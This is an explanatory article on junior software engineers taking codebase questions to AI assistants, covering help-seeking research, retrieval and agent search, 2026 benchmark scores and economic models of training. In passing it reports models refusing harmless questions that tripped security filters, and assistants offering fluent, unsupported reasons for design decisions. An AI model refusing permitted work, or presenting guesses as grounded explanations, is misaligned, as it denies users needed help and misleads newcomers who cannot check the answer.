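# Junior engineers asking AI instead of colleagues: benefits, dependence and effects on learning in software teams

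## Why junior engineers left questions unasked

A junior engineer is a software engineer, or an intern, in roughly the first two years of professional work. Much of the job is learning the codebase, which is all the source code of a product or company, often millions of lines that other people wrote. Documentation explains some of it. To understand the rest, newcomers traditionally had to read the code, guess or ask a colleague, and many put off asking because they feared looking incompetent or wasting the colleague's time.

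Junior engineers can now also take their questions to AI models. A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, answers questions and writes code in a conversation, and the person applies the result. A coding agent, such as Claude Code, searches files, runs commands and edits code itself over many steps. In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) make the same distinction, noting that a programmer using an agent mainly reviews changes and approves or rejects them. They also define juniors more narrowly, as those with one year or less of full-time experience. Engineers and researchers disagree about whether newcomers who take questions to an AI model end up understanding the system better or worse.

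### Asking, searching or guessing

Suppose a new hire is asked to reduce the number of failed payments in a job that charges customers' cards every night. When a charge fails, the job retries it up to three times and then stops. Raising the limit to five would take one line of code, but the new hire wonders why it is three.

Searching only partly answers the new hire's question. The code contains the retry limit but not the reason for it. The change history, which records who altered each line and when, shows that a colleague set the limit four years ago with the note "fix retries". Guessing is quicker, but there are several plausible explanations. The number may have been arbitrary, in which case five would do no harm, or the bank may charge a fee for each further attempt, or a fourth attempt may once have billed some customers twice. The colleague could probably settle the matter in two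 minutes, but asking would interrupt their work and reveal that the new hire does not know something that may be obvious to everyone else on the team, which could damage the new hire's reputation. A search takes only the new hire's own time, and nobody sees it. A guess takes even less time, but a wrong one may harm customers.

The payment job raises other questions too, and who or what can answer them depends on their kind. A how-to question is about general technique, such as how to write a retry loop in Python, and any competent programmer anywhere could answer it. A system question is about how this particular codebase works, such as what happens to a customer's order after the third failure. A patient reader can find the answer by tracing the code. A why question is about the reason for a decision, such as why the job makes three attempts. The code shows the decision, but the reason may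 survive only in the memory of the person who made it. Such reasons are an example of tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down. Feng and colleagues mention another example, an experienced engineer's sense of where to look first when something breaks.

### What engineers need to know, and whom they asked

Well before AI models could answer engineers' questions, Jonathan Sillito, Gail Murphy and Kris De Volder catalogued them by watching two groups of programmers change existing programs. One group was new to a medium-sized codebase, and the other consisted of professionals working on code they already knew. The researchers identified 44 kinds of question, which *Paper Reading* (2022), a set of notes on the research, lists in four groups. A programmer first looks for a focus point, such as the line that sets the retry limit, and then asks what calls that code and what it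 calls. Later questions are about understanding a connected set of pieces as a whole, and finally about how several such sets relate to one another. Nearly all of these are system questions, which a programmer can in principle answer from the code.

Coworkers were developers' most frequent source of information in *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams* (Ko, DeLine and Venolia, 2007), a study of 17 developers at Microsoft. An observer sat with each developer in 90-minute sessions, asked to be treated as a newcomer shadowing the job, and noted minute by minute what the developer was trying to find out, where they looked and whether they found it. The notes yielded 21 types of information that developers sought. Developers checked whether a coworker was available almost as often as they looked at the output of their compiler or debugger, the basic tools for building a program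 and finding its faults.

How-to questions were the easiest to answer, since developers could often look in public documentation or copy from an example. Questions about design were harder. Six of the 17 developers wanted to know at some point why code had been written the way it was, and this was among the questions that most often went unanswered. Design knowledge usually existed only in coworkers' heads. Written records were scattered across bug reports, email threads and personal notebooks, and developers rarely searched them because they expected them to be out of date. One developer described long design meetings that ended in agreement, but said "what never gets written in the spec is why we decided on that". All but two of the developers put off decisions because they lacked design knowledge.

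System questions could also take a long time to answer. *The Next IDE* (Venolia, 2010), a set of slides by one of the researchers, shows that developers spent up to 21 minutes searching for the code that had caused a particular program state. They deferred or abandoned more of these searches than they completed. Finding out what coworkers were doing took a minute on average and usually succeeded.

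For *Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code* (2010), LaToza and Myers asked 179 professional developers at Microsoft which hard questions about code they had recently faced. They sorted the replies into 94 distinct questions in 21 categories. The category with the most reports, 42, was rationale, which included why code was written one way and not another, whether it was intentional or a hack, and how it had ever worked. LaToza and Myers found no research tool that addressed these questions. Questions about the system, such as what a piece of code does, where a function lives, what depends on it and where a value comes from, were more numerous in total but spread over many categories. The counts cover questions that developers at one company remembered as hard, and do not measure how often each question comes up.

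In a second study, LaToza and Myers (2010) surveyed 460 developers about "reachability questions", which are questions about whether and how a program can get from one point in its code to another. The developers reported asking such questions more than nine times a day, and 82% rated at least one of them somewhat hard to answer or worse. Among 13 developers observed in a laboratory, half of the bugs they introduced were connected with such questions. Wrong guesses about how a system works are therefore a common cause of bugs.

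Most of the people in these studies were not new, and they had difficulty getting answers largely because colleagues were away or busy. The studies therefore offer little evidence about embarrassment. An observer also can't easily record a question that nobody asks. Ko and colleagues accidentally saw something close to this when, several times, a visitor looked into a developer's office, saw the observer and left without interrupting.

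Engineers went on relying on one another despite the trouble, partly because talking worked. In a 2006 survey of 157 Microsoft programmers, described in *Making Software*, a collection edited by Oram and Wilson (2010), respondents spent more time on communication than on any other activity and rated unplanned face-to-face conversation as its most effective form. Some of the developers whom Ko and colleagues observed found it a pleasant and efficient way to pass on design knowledge, because nobody spent effort writing an explanation that might never be read. That arrangement suits people who are comfortable walking into an office and starting a conversation, but a new hire has to build up the confidence to do so.

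### New hires at Microsoft

Begel and Simon (2008) looked most closely at how beginners handled this, in *Novice Software Developers, All Over Again*. For two months they shadowed new developers in their first six months at Microsoft as they coded, debugged, designed and dealt with their teams. They observed only eight recent graduates, for 85 hours in total, according to the companion paper, *Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job*. The graduates also kept video diaries, in which they answered questions such as how they knew when they were stuck and what they did about it.

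Begel and Simon listed several misconceptions that hindered newcomers, including "I must do everything myself so that I look good to my manager." Newcomers who believed this waited too long to seek help, and some tried to hide problems they felt they should have been able to solve. They lost time and took longer to settle into the team. They sometimes kept working on a problem that their teammates considered not worth solving, or someone else's to solve, which they would have learned by asking one question early on. In their chapter in Oram and Wilson's collection, Begel and Simon write that new employees feel a need to prove to their managers that they are smart, productive and infallible.

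Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, took the belief to be universal among the eight. In *Expect Less, Get More?* (2012), he found that striking because their backgrounds were so varied: four had bachelor's degrees, one a master's and three doctorates, and they had studied in six countries. Begel and Simon are more careful in their later chapter in Oram and Wilson, where they write that they saw the belief mostly in hires from outside the United States and not at all in those native to it. But only two of the eight had their basic education in the US, so the contrast may rest on a couple of people. This evidence is too thin to support a theory of national culture or the claim that every new engineer is afraid to ask.

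Junior engineers also left questions unasked for reasons other than fear. *The Struggles of New Graduates* (2008), notes on a talk by Begel, describes newcomers as good at programming and design but bad at reflecting on their own progress, particularly at knowing when they are stuck. Someone who does not notice being stuck will not consider asking for help. The notes also describe newcomers as naive in how they ask questions. Even the experienced developers whom Ko and colleagues observed found it hard to describe a complicated situation in a running program, and beginners know fewer of the words they would need.

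Begel notes in *Help, I Need Somebody!* that companies often assign a new developer a mentor who offers advice before the newcomer has to ask for it. This removes the embarrassment of asking, but it takes up the mentor's time, and the mentor must partly guess what the newcomer doesn't know.

### What a question costs the asker

Psychologists and management researchers have studied reluctance to ask for help in many kinds of work. *Seeking Help in Times of Need*, a University of Michigan guide for managers that draws on 1997 and 1999 papers by Fiona Lee, a psychologist there, attributes this reluctance to pressure to appear competent, superior and independent. In later work, Lee found that Americans felt they had a lot to lose by asking for help when the problem was central to their identity. For someone just hired to write code, failing to understand a piece of code comes fairly close to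 that kind of problem.

Lee found that leaders and others of high status, who had power to lose by looking weak, were the least likely to seek help, which doesn't entirely fit the picture of the timid junior. This suggests that juniors should ask more than seniors, and perhaps they do, since they have more to ask about. However, one naive question will hardly damage a senior engineer's reputation, while colleagues have little else by which to judge a new hire. None of these studies compared juniors and seniors on the same question about the same code, which would be necessary to separate the two effects.

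The team matters as well as the person. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, defines psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can ask a question, admit a mistake or disagree without being punished or humiliated. In Edmondson's 1999 study of work teams at a manufacturing company, teams with more psychological safety also did more to learn, such as seeking feedback and talking about errors. This is a correlation, and the effect could run both ways, since people who ask each other questions freely will also come to feel safe. Still, it suggests that the same new hire might ask about the retry limit in one team and keep quiet in another.

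### How far the fear is mistaken

In Stanford University's *Asking for help is hard, but people want to help*, the psychologist Xuan Zhao explains that some people fear seeming incompetent, weak or inferior, and reports research in which people regularly underestimated how willing others were to help. According to a press release that Higher Ed Dive (2017) carried, helpers who have agreed feel obliged to follow through, and they go to greater lengths than the people asking expect.

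Potential helpers also misjudge the situation. Across four studies, Bohns and Flynn (2010) found in *Why didn't you just ask?* that they underestimate how much embarrassment affects the decision to ask, and so may overestimate how many people will come to them. A team lead who says "ask me anything" and then hears nothing may conclude that the new hire is doing fine. The paper's abstract adds that potential helpers may be less willing than help-seekers to put resources into a support programme that few people use. The two errors reinforce each other because the newcomer stays silent and the senior colleague sees no reason to make asking easier.

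Alison Wood Brooks, Francesca Gino and Maurice Schweitzer ran experiments on whether asking for advice makes a person look incompetent. They found that people who asked about a difficult task could seem more competent to the person they asked. One of the researchers described limits to this effect for Scientific American. People who were asked for advice in an area they had named as their own weakness were puzzled and thought less of the asker, while asking about a very easy task neither raised nor lowered the asker's standing. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 over findings of misconduct in other papers, which she has disputed, so it is safer not to rely much on this work alone.

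The fear of looking incompetent is exaggerated but not baseless. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Leadership Style That Can Make Men Look Inferior* cites research going back to the 1970s in which asking for help led others to question the asker's competence, and a newer study of leaders in which the damage was greater for men. The new hire with the payment job is in a fairly good position, because the person to ask is the one who set the limit, and nobody could expect a newcomer to know the reason. Asking a how-to question that a search engine would answer in a minute is less comfortable. And an experiment with a single request is weak evidence about someone who has ten questions a week for the same two colleagues.

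The fear of admitting ignorance can persist even when feedback is good. Brooker, who started work after a doctorate, worried that admitting ignorance would make the manager and mentor regret the hire. Brooker later recognized that the pressure had come from within, that feedback had been almost uniformly positive, and that nobody had hired a newcomer for knowledge of systems that only the company's own staff could have seen. Several of Begel and Simon's graduates came to a similar view within two months and said in their final interviews that their early worries had been unrealistic, but by then the weeks when they had the most to ask had passed.

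### What the asker should come away with

University of Illinois' *How asking for help can benefit (or hurt) your job review* (2021) describes research by Liu and Chen that separates autonomous help-seeking, in which people ask in order to learn, from dependent help-seeking, in which they just want the problem solved. Seeing work as a chance to grow led to more autonomous help-seeking, while red tape, office politics and unclear roles led to more dependent help-seeking. A new hire could ask a colleague or an AI model about the retry limit for either reason. Asking the AI removes most of the embarrassment and avoids interrupting a colleague, but it doesn't determine whether the new hire is trying to learn.

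A learner should gain code comprehension, which here means being able to say what code does, why it is built that way and what a change would affect. *GazePrinter* (Kuang, Söderberg and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as inferring the meaning of source code. It explains that a whole codebase is much harder to understand than a single file because many people have written it at different times, in different styles and with different ways of thinking. It also describes systematic readers, who work out the structure of a program and how its parts affect one another, and as-needed readers, who look only at the code relevant to their task and often end up with a partial understanding. As-needed reading is a sensible way to fix one bug, but a newcomer who is given every answer ready-made could fix many bugs that way and still not know what a change to the payment job would break.

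Whether that happens is a question about dependence, which means doing worse without the assistant than if one had never used it. An engineer who works faster with an assistant and slows down when it is switched off is not necessarily dependent, because they might have worked at that slower speed anyway. Testing for dependence requires a comparison with similar people who learned without the tool. Feeling dependent is a separate matter, since people can overestimate or underestimate their dependence.

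Researchers often report the result of such a comparison as an effect size. The usual measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

If engineers who learned a codebase with an assistant average 62 points on a test of it and those who learned without one average 70, the gap is 8 points. If individual scores typically lie about 10 points from their group's average, that gap is an effect size of 0.8 in favour of working without the assistant. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If scores also follow a bell curve, about four in five of the people who learned without the assistant would score above the average of those who used it.

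## How an assistant answers a question about a codebase, and how often it is right

An AI model can use only what it learned in training and the text it receives with the question. Training rarely covers a company's private code, and the code is usually too long to send in full. *RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 50 public projects, which average about 1,200 files and 380,000 lines each. Most of the work is therefore finding the few hundred lines relevant to the question.

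An engineer can find the relevant function and paste it into a chat assistant, but the model then sees only that function. Even short functions call helper functions elsewhere in the project, as Nachuma and Zibran (2026) point out in *COMPRENDIA*, and the model has to infer what the helpers do from their names. Those names can be misleading, since a helper called `charge_once` may charge twice. Most tools that find the code themselves use one of two methods.

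### Retrieving passages from an index

The older method prepares the codebase in advance. A program cuts the code into passages, often one function each, and a small AI model turns each passage into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the program turns it into an embedding too, finds the passages closest to it and sends them to the main model along with the question. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

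similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the question's list, p is the passage's, q · p is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |q| and |p| are their lengths when drawn as arrows. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If q is (3, 4), a passage with p = (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96, and one with p = (4, −3) scores 0, so the program would send the first passage.

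This method can connect a question about "failed payments" with a function called `handle_declined_card`, although they have no word in common. But it can also pick passages that resemble the question without answering it, and miss the line with the answer because that line may look nothing like the question. For example, a settings file that contains only `MAX_RETRIES = 3` looks much like any other settings file. The index also goes out of date whenever someone changes the code, until the program rebuilds it. Nachuma and Zibran add that the choice of passages changes with the embedding model and that the engineer cannot check why the program picked them. Their tool instead follows the connections between pieces of code, up to two steps from the selected function, and shows the engineer which pieces it included.

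### Letting an agent search

A coding agent can search a codebase without an index, as an engineer would. *SWE-QA-Pro* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple agent of this type, which can search for keywords, view part of a file or folder, run a few read-only commands, or finish. After each action, the model reads the result and chooses the next one, for up to 25 turns.

Suppose the new hire with the payment job asks an agent why the job retries a failed charge three times, and whether five would be safe. The search might go like this:

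1. The agent lists the main folders, searches file names for "payment" and "billing", and finds `nightly_charge.py`.
2. It searches the text of all files for "retry". Most matches concern emails and downloads, so it narrows the search to the billing folder, where a settings file contains `MAX_RETRIES = 3`.
3. It opens the settings file and finds no comment explaining the number.
4. It searches for other uses of `MAX_RETRIES` and finds two, one in the nightly job and one in the code that issues refunds.
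5. It opens the nightly job and follows the function that charges a card to its definition. After the last retry fails, the function marks the order as unpaid, and another function cancels it.
6. It opens the job's tests, which are short programs that check the code. One confirms that the job stops after three retries.
7. It looks up the last change to the line in the version history and finds the colleague's "fix retries" note, attached to a change that lowered the limit from ten to three and did nothing else.

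The agent now has good evidence about how the system works, including that the same setting controls refunds, which the new hire had not thought to ask about. It still has no evidence about why the colleague chose three.

Agents built on recent models search much more than this. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, which makes training data and tests for AI models, recorded agents' actions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 handed parts of the search to other agents in 96% of its attempts at codebase questions, and used an average of 2.6 such agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did most of its searching early and ran programs near the end. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* leaderboard reports that GPT-5.4 ran hundreds of commands per question. Planning the search also seems to help. *DeepRepoQA*, a 2026 paper, describes an agent that compares several possible lines of search before committing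 to one, and reports scores 4–7% better than other agents' scores.

### What neither method finds

Both methods are limited to the code they can reach. The payment job may send its requests through a separate service whose code is in another team's repository (a store for one project's code and history). If that service tries each request three times, every retry by the job can reach the bank as three requests, and raising the job's retry limit by two could add six. An agent with access only to the payment repository would miss this, and the files it opened might contain no sign that anything was missing.

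Some behaviour appears only when the system runs. One of Scale Labs' test questions is similar to the new hire's: if a mail server has a low limit on attempts and the receiving server never responds, what is the exact sequence of attempts, how long does each take, and what does the server log? Reading the code gives only a partial answer, because the timing depends on several components. Unlike a retrieval index, an agent can run the system if someone gives it a safe copy, but a company may not want it to run a job that charges real cards.

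Agents that can run the software do not always do so. Raghavendra and colleagues used an AI model to classify why the best agents' answers missed required points. For Claude models, 46% of the misses occurred because the agent explained the code when the question called for evidence from a running program. GPT models more often ran the experiments but left part of the question unanswered.

No search can find reasons that nobody wrote down. Kara, İsmail and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem while developing *LACY*, an onboarding tool, with the appliance maker Beko. Staff there said that only one or two people understood some critical parts of the code, that people who knew the design decisions had left, and that developers often updated the code without updating its documentation. Beko's IT director estimated that a fifth of the code handles the critical business logic and said that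 "AI cannot tell you which 20%". This is one manager's opinion, at a company that was helping to build a tool around experts' explanations, but it is consistent with earlier studies, which found that developers rely on coworkers' memory for design knowledge.

### Plausible reasons without evidence

An assistant that finds no reason for the limit of three retries can say so, or it can write that the limit "prevents duplicate charges and avoids excessive bank fees". That explanation comes from the model's general knowledge of payment systems, not from the code or its history. It is plausible, because many payment systems limit retries for those reasons, and it may be true. If the answer cites the settings file, the citation shows that the limit exists but not why. The new hire could easily mistake the explanation for the colleague's actual reason.

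In *Code-QA-Bench*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models answer questions about a codebase with and without access to it. They asked four models 528 questions about ten well-known Python projects under three conditions: with no access to the project, with the code but no comments or documentation, and with the full project. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.50 without access and 0.86 in each of the other two conditions. Without access, the models scored highest on "why" questions, at 0.54, compared with 0.48 to 0.50 for the other kinds.

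Zhang and colleagues conclude that models reproduce the reasons behind famous projects' designs from their training data. Another possible explanation is that design reasons are often conventional, so a good guess overlaps with the right answer. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. For a private codebase, the answers would all be guesses, and the wrong ones would be harder to notice because some would be right.

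Access to the code improves an answer's correctness more than its clarity. When Lyu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 answer without opening the project, a grading model gave its answers 9.2 out of 10 for clarity and 3.4 for correctness. With the agent's tools, correctness rose to 6.9 and clarity stayed about the same. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but readers would have had little sign of which of its answers were based on evidence.

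### How researchers collect and grade the questions

Researchers call this task repository question answering, and since 2025 they have built benchmarks, or standard tests, for it. *SWE-QA* (2025), which set the pattern for several later ones, has 720 questions on 15 Python projects, split equally among what, why, where and how questions. Answering one requires information from an average of about nine functions in three files. Later researchers worried that models could answer questions about popular projects from their training data, so Lyu and colleagues chose 26 lesser-known projects and removed questions that strong models could answer without seeing the code.

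The questions come from different sources. Yang and colleagues took 500 from GitHub Discussions, where users of a project ask its developers for help, and treated the community's accepted answer as correct. Professional engineers wrote the 124 questions in *SWE Atlas* after studying each project, and made them deliberately vague, as real questions often are. In *RepoEviAgent*, Hu (2026) had AI agents explore projects and write questions, reference answers and grading criteria, then selected 334 questions for people to review.

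An AI model usually does the grading as well, by comparing each answer with a reference. Giving each answer a single overall mark is unreliable. Yang and colleagues found that the same grading model gave one answer 50% on one run and 90% on another, because it treated the same claim first as an error and then as useful extra detail. They replaced the overall mark with a checklist of specific facts, which roughly halved the variation between runs. The checklist also lowered the marks, in GPT-5.2's case from 91% to 76%. Raghavendra and colleagues checked their grading model against people on 200 checklist decisions. Agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so graders of this kind seem reliable when the criteria are specific.

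Percentages from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable because the benchmarks score answers differently. Yang and colleagues give partial credit, while *SWE Atlas* and Hu's benchmark count an answer as correct only if it meets every required criterion, so an answer with nine of ten required facts fails. In one case, GPT-5.4 started a copy of an email service, sent test messages and correctly showed how replies could reach the wrong user. Its answer failed because it never tested what happens when a reply matches no user, though a new hire might still have found it very useful.

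All these benchmarks leave out the hardest part of the payment question. Yang and colleagues dropped any question that could not be answered from the code and the question's own text. In the reference answers to their 528 questions, Zhang and colleagues deleted claims supported only by documentation. Raghavendra and colleagues erased each project's version history before the test so that agents could not look up later changes. Step seven of the payment search would therefore have found nothing. A careful reader can work out the answers to most "why" questions in these tests from the code. Good scores on them are little evidence of how well an assistant handles questions about reasons that exist only in a colleague's memory.

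### Scores in 2026

In May 2026 the best score on the codebase questions in *SWE Atlas* was 40.8%, by GPT-5.4. By autumn Scale Labs listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 63.2%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 60.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 59.1%. These three are effectively level, because the margins of error are about five points. Some models refused harmless questions that set off their security filters, and Scale Labs scored each refusal as zero.

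Hu's results from November 2026 give the most recent breakdown by kind of question. The table shows the percentage of answers that met every required criterion, for all five models Hu tested, for the best of them (GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI) and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Kind of question | Average of five models | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a library or interface | 63.0 | 80.0 | 70.0 |
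| Getting to know the codebase | 58.2 | 75.4 | 50.9 |
| Finding the cause of a fault | 57.3 | 81.8 | 52.3 |
| Security | 55.2 | 79.0 | 59.7 |
| Architecture and design | 49.0 | 73.1 | 46.2 |
| How data is structured and changes | 41.7 | 75.0 | 33.3 |
| Handling errors | 32.3 | 61.5 | 7.7 |
| Things happening at the same time | 15.0 | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| All questions | 53.6 | 76.3 | 51.5 |

Models do best on questions about one identifiable piece of code and worse when they have to combine many pieces or work out how a program behaves when something fails. The payment question belongs under error handling, near the bottom of the table. But the last two kinds contain only 13 and 8 questions, so one more right answer would raise a model's score by about 8 or 13 points. GLM-5.3 helped to select the material from which Hu built the benchmark, which may have favoured it. Hu gave every model the same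 minimal set of tools. GPT-5.4 scored 36.3% on *SWE Atlas* with that set and 40.8% with OpenAI's own coding agent, so an engineer using the model developer's own coding agent may get somewhat better answers than those in the table.

Older results show a similar but weaker pattern across kinds of question. With five models from 2025 or earlier, Lyu and colleagues found that "where" questions were easiest, at 40.0 points out of 50, and "why" questions hardest, at 36.8. The low "why" score came mainly from questions about performance. Questions about design reasons averaged 38.5, higher than "what" questions, perhaps because the reference answers also came from people and models reading the code rather than from the developers who had made the decisions.

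Answers also vary from one attempt to the next, which an average doesn't show. Raghavendra and colleagues ran each task three times, including tasks in which agents wrote tests or reorganised code. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 43.5% of attempts but got only 29.2% of tasks right all three times. Two new hires who ask the same agent the same question could therefore get different accounts of the system.

### How answers go wrong

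Yang and colleagues used an AI model to sort the low-scoring answers of three leading models from around the start of 2026 by type of problem. In 33% of these answers, the answering model had found the right code but misread it. Another 28% were vague or incomplete, and 19% missed relevant files. Only 4% mentioned functions or files that did not exist, the error language models are best known for.

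The remaining 16% showed what the researchers call edit bias, in which the model proposes new code when it should explain the existing system. In one case, a user asked whether the developers could add a setting for where a program saves its logs, thinking that a different location would avoid an error on Windows. GPT-5.2's answer was yes, with a detailed plan for the new setting. The project's maintainer saw that the location was irrelevant. The program was trying to create a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, and Windows did not allow the user to do that, so the new setting would not have stopped the crash. Copying the file instead solved the problem.

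Newcomers are more likely than others to ask questions that rest on a mistaken assumption. The new hire's question about five retries may be one. If the charges fail because the cards have expired, more retries won't help. A colleague who knows the job might ask which payments are failing, while an agent with edit bias would change the number of retries from three to five.

### What the asker can check

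The grading models in these benchmarks are given a reference answer, but a new hire has only the assistant's answer, which is often long. In Hu's tests, the models' average answer length ranged from 1,260 to 2,553 words, and longer answers were not reliably better. A clearly written answer can also get facts wrong. GPT-5.2, which had the best overall score in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, scored 85% for clarity and 60% for its facts.

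The rarest errors, such as invented functions, are also the easiest to catch, because an engineer who looks for the function will not find it. To catch a misreading, the engineer has to open the right file and understand it better than the model did, which newcomers lack the ability to do. If the model misses a file, nothing in the answer shows it. None of these benchmarks measures how often a junior engineer would notice any of these errors, or whether a senior engineer would do better. *SWE Atlas* also allows only one question and one answer, so it does not test whether a follow-up such as "where is that written down?" would expose an unsupported reason.

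The benchmarks do not test what the reader learns, either. Nachuma and Zibran say they measured what their tool sends to the model, not whether developers understand the code better. A correct explanation of the payment job would get full marks even if the new hire skipped to the last line, changed the number, and could not explain what a higher limit would do to refunds.

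## What economics and the psychology of learning predict

A new hire decides many times a week whether to ask a colleague, ask an AI assistant or work something out alone. Economists have modelled how the time and effort each option takes affect what people learn at work, and psychologists have tested how the effort of reaching an answer affects memory of it. Their theories partly conflict, so they cannot settle whether assistants help newcomers understand a codebase, but researchers can use them to decide what to look for in the data.

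### A rule for asking

Suppose the new hire counts every cost and benefit in minutes. The answer to a question has a value B, which is the work it would save. Asking a colleague takes time c and has a reputational cost s, the number of minutes the new hire would give up to avoid looking ignorant. If the colleague knows the answer, it makes sense to ask when

B > c + s

Asking an assistant costs no reputation, but the answer may be wrong. If it is right with probability q, a wrong answer causes a loss L, and asking takes time k, it makes sense to ask when

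qB − (1 − q)L > k

Two cases with invented numbers illustrate the rule. In the first, the new hire wants to know what happens to an order after the third failed charge, and the answer would save 30 minutes of reading. A colleague could answer in 5 minutes, but the new hire would give up 40 minutes to avoid the embarrassment of asking. Together these 45 minutes exceed the 30 saved, so the new hire doesn't ask. An assistant takes 2 minutes and is right nine times in ten, and a wrong answer would waste an hour. Asking it therefore saves 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 60 − 2 = 19 minutes on average.

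In the second case, the new hire wants to know why the job makes three attempts. The right answer would save 300 minutes by preventing a faulty change, and a wrong one would waste 600. Nobody wrote the reason down, so the assistant's guess has a 30% chance of being right. Asking the assistant has an expected value of 0.3 × 300 − 0.7 × 600 − 2 = −332 minutes. Asking the colleague still takes 45 minutes and is now worth 255 minutes.

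The higher stakes in the second case hardly affect whether the assistant is worth asking. Its accuracy must be at least (L + k) / (B + L), which is 69% in the first case and 67% in the second. The assistant falls short in the second case because the answer isn't in the code. The rule therefore implies that whether a question goes to the assistant will depend mainly on where the answer is, and less on how much the question matters.

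However, the new hire has to estimate q, and a fluent explanation makes it easy to guess too high. A new hire who wrongly believed the assistant was 90% accurate on the second question would expect to gain 208 minutes from using it. Asking the colleague would still gain more, at 255 minutes. But if s were 100 instead of 40, asking the colleague would gain only 195 and the new hire would choose the assistant, so the people most afraid to ask are the most exposed to invented reasons. If s fell below 6, the colleague would be the better choice even for the first question.

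The rule also accounts only for an answer's immediate value. A newcomer could always follow it, save time on every question, and still know little about the system after a year.

### Solving a problem or passing it up

Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, proposed in 2000 that firms arrange staff in layers to save experts' time. Workers solve common problems and pass rare ones up to experts. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, restates the model with problem difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1. A worker with knowledge z can solve a share z of problems and passes up the rest, each of which takes an amount h of an expert's time. If z is 0.8 and h is 0.1, a worker passes up one problem in five and uses 2% of an expert's time, so one expert can support 50 workers. If z is 0.6, the expert can support only 25.

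In a simplified calculation, a worker should learn to solve a kind of problem if it will come up more than *a/h* times, where *a* is the hours it takes to learn and *h* is the hours it takes to ask for help each time. If learning takes six hours and asking takes half an hour, a junior engineer should learn to solve the kinds of problem that will come up more than 12 times.

Faster communication and faster learning have opposite effects on how much a junior should learn. If the time to ask a question falls to six minutes, the junior should learn only what will come up more than 60 times. If asking still takes half an hour but learning falls to one hour, the junior should learn anything that will come up more than twice.

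An assistant can reduce the time it takes both to ask and to learn, since it answers at once and can explain the code at whatever level the junior wants. The incentive to learn depends on the ratio between these times. If the assistant cuts asking from 30 minutes to 2, it must also cut learning from six hours to 24 minutes, or the junior has good reason to learn less than before. Learning less would be a reasonable choice, provided that the assistant stays available and its answers are right. In a later version of the theory, *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006) found that less skilled people learn relatively less in an organisation than they would if everyone worked alone, because they can rely on others' knowledge.

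Bloom, Garicano and colleagues tested the theory on manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries in *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization* (2014). Some technologies, such as design software for production staff and planning systems for plant managers, gave workers information directly. Where these were better, workers and managers made more decisions themselves. Data networks, which make it easier to consult someone else, were associated with less autonomy for both groups. The pattern held when the researchers used differences in telecommunication costs between countries, which arose from regulation rather than firms' choices. But autonomy is only a proxy for knowledge, and no factory technology of that period both gave workers information directly and made it easier to ask for help, as an AI assistant does.

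Garicano also distinguishes AI that people consult from AI that works alone. When novices consult AI, they do the work themselves and ask for help with harder problems, which raises their output most. A junior who asks an agent how the payment job works is using AI this way. AI that works alone takes over routine work and displaces the people who did it. If a manager gives the agent the whole task, the junior may never have a reason to ask how the job works.

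### Whether training still pays

Firms have long worried that if they train people in skills that are useful elsewhere, rivals will hire them away. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that employers deal with this by having juniors do paid work as they learn. A law firm, for example, can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour and recover the cost of training before the associate leaves. In software, having juniors fix small bugs similarly helps employers recover that cost.

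Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, modelled what happens when AI does such work. They assume that trainees cannot afford training and cannot credibly promise to pay for it later, so they work in exchange for it. AI then raises the knowledge trainees need before they are useful, but it also raises how much a fully trained person can produce. Kim (2026), in *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?*, describes this as raising the floor and the ceiling. In the model, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI if the ratio of ceiling to floor exceeds e (about 2.72).

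A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose a trainee with knowledge X produces X a year, and a fully trained worker produces V. Training lasts T years, during which the expert keeps the trainee's output, and the trainee can leave at any time. At an interest rate r, leaving with knowledge X is worth X/r to the trainee, while staying for the remaining t years is worth Ve^(−rt)/r. The expert wants a productive trainee, but one who knows too much will leave, so the expert teaches just fast enough to keep the two values equal. Knowledge then grows from Ve^(−rT) to V during training, and the expert's total gain, discounted to the start, is TVe^(−rT). That gain is greatest when T = 1/r, so the trainee starts with knowledge V/e, or 37% of the full amount.

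If AI can do everything that someone below a certain level can do, trainees below that level earn the expert nothing. If V is more than e times that level, trainees would have started above it anyway, so the plan doesn't change. Otherwise, they must start with more knowledge, which leaves the expert less to sell. For example, if a trained engineer produces 300 a day and AI can replace anyone who produces less than 100, the ratio is 3 and training isn't affected. If better AI raises these figures to 320 and 200, the ratio falls to 1.6, training shrinks to less than half its former length, and the expert gains about 15% less from it. Training may still continue when the ratio is below e if V has risen enough, but this isn't guaranteed.

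Garicano and Rayo changed the ratio between versions of their paper. They first compared the trained worker with AI working alone. The later abstract of *Training in the Age of AI* compares that worker with a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. Either ratio would be hard to measure for a software team.

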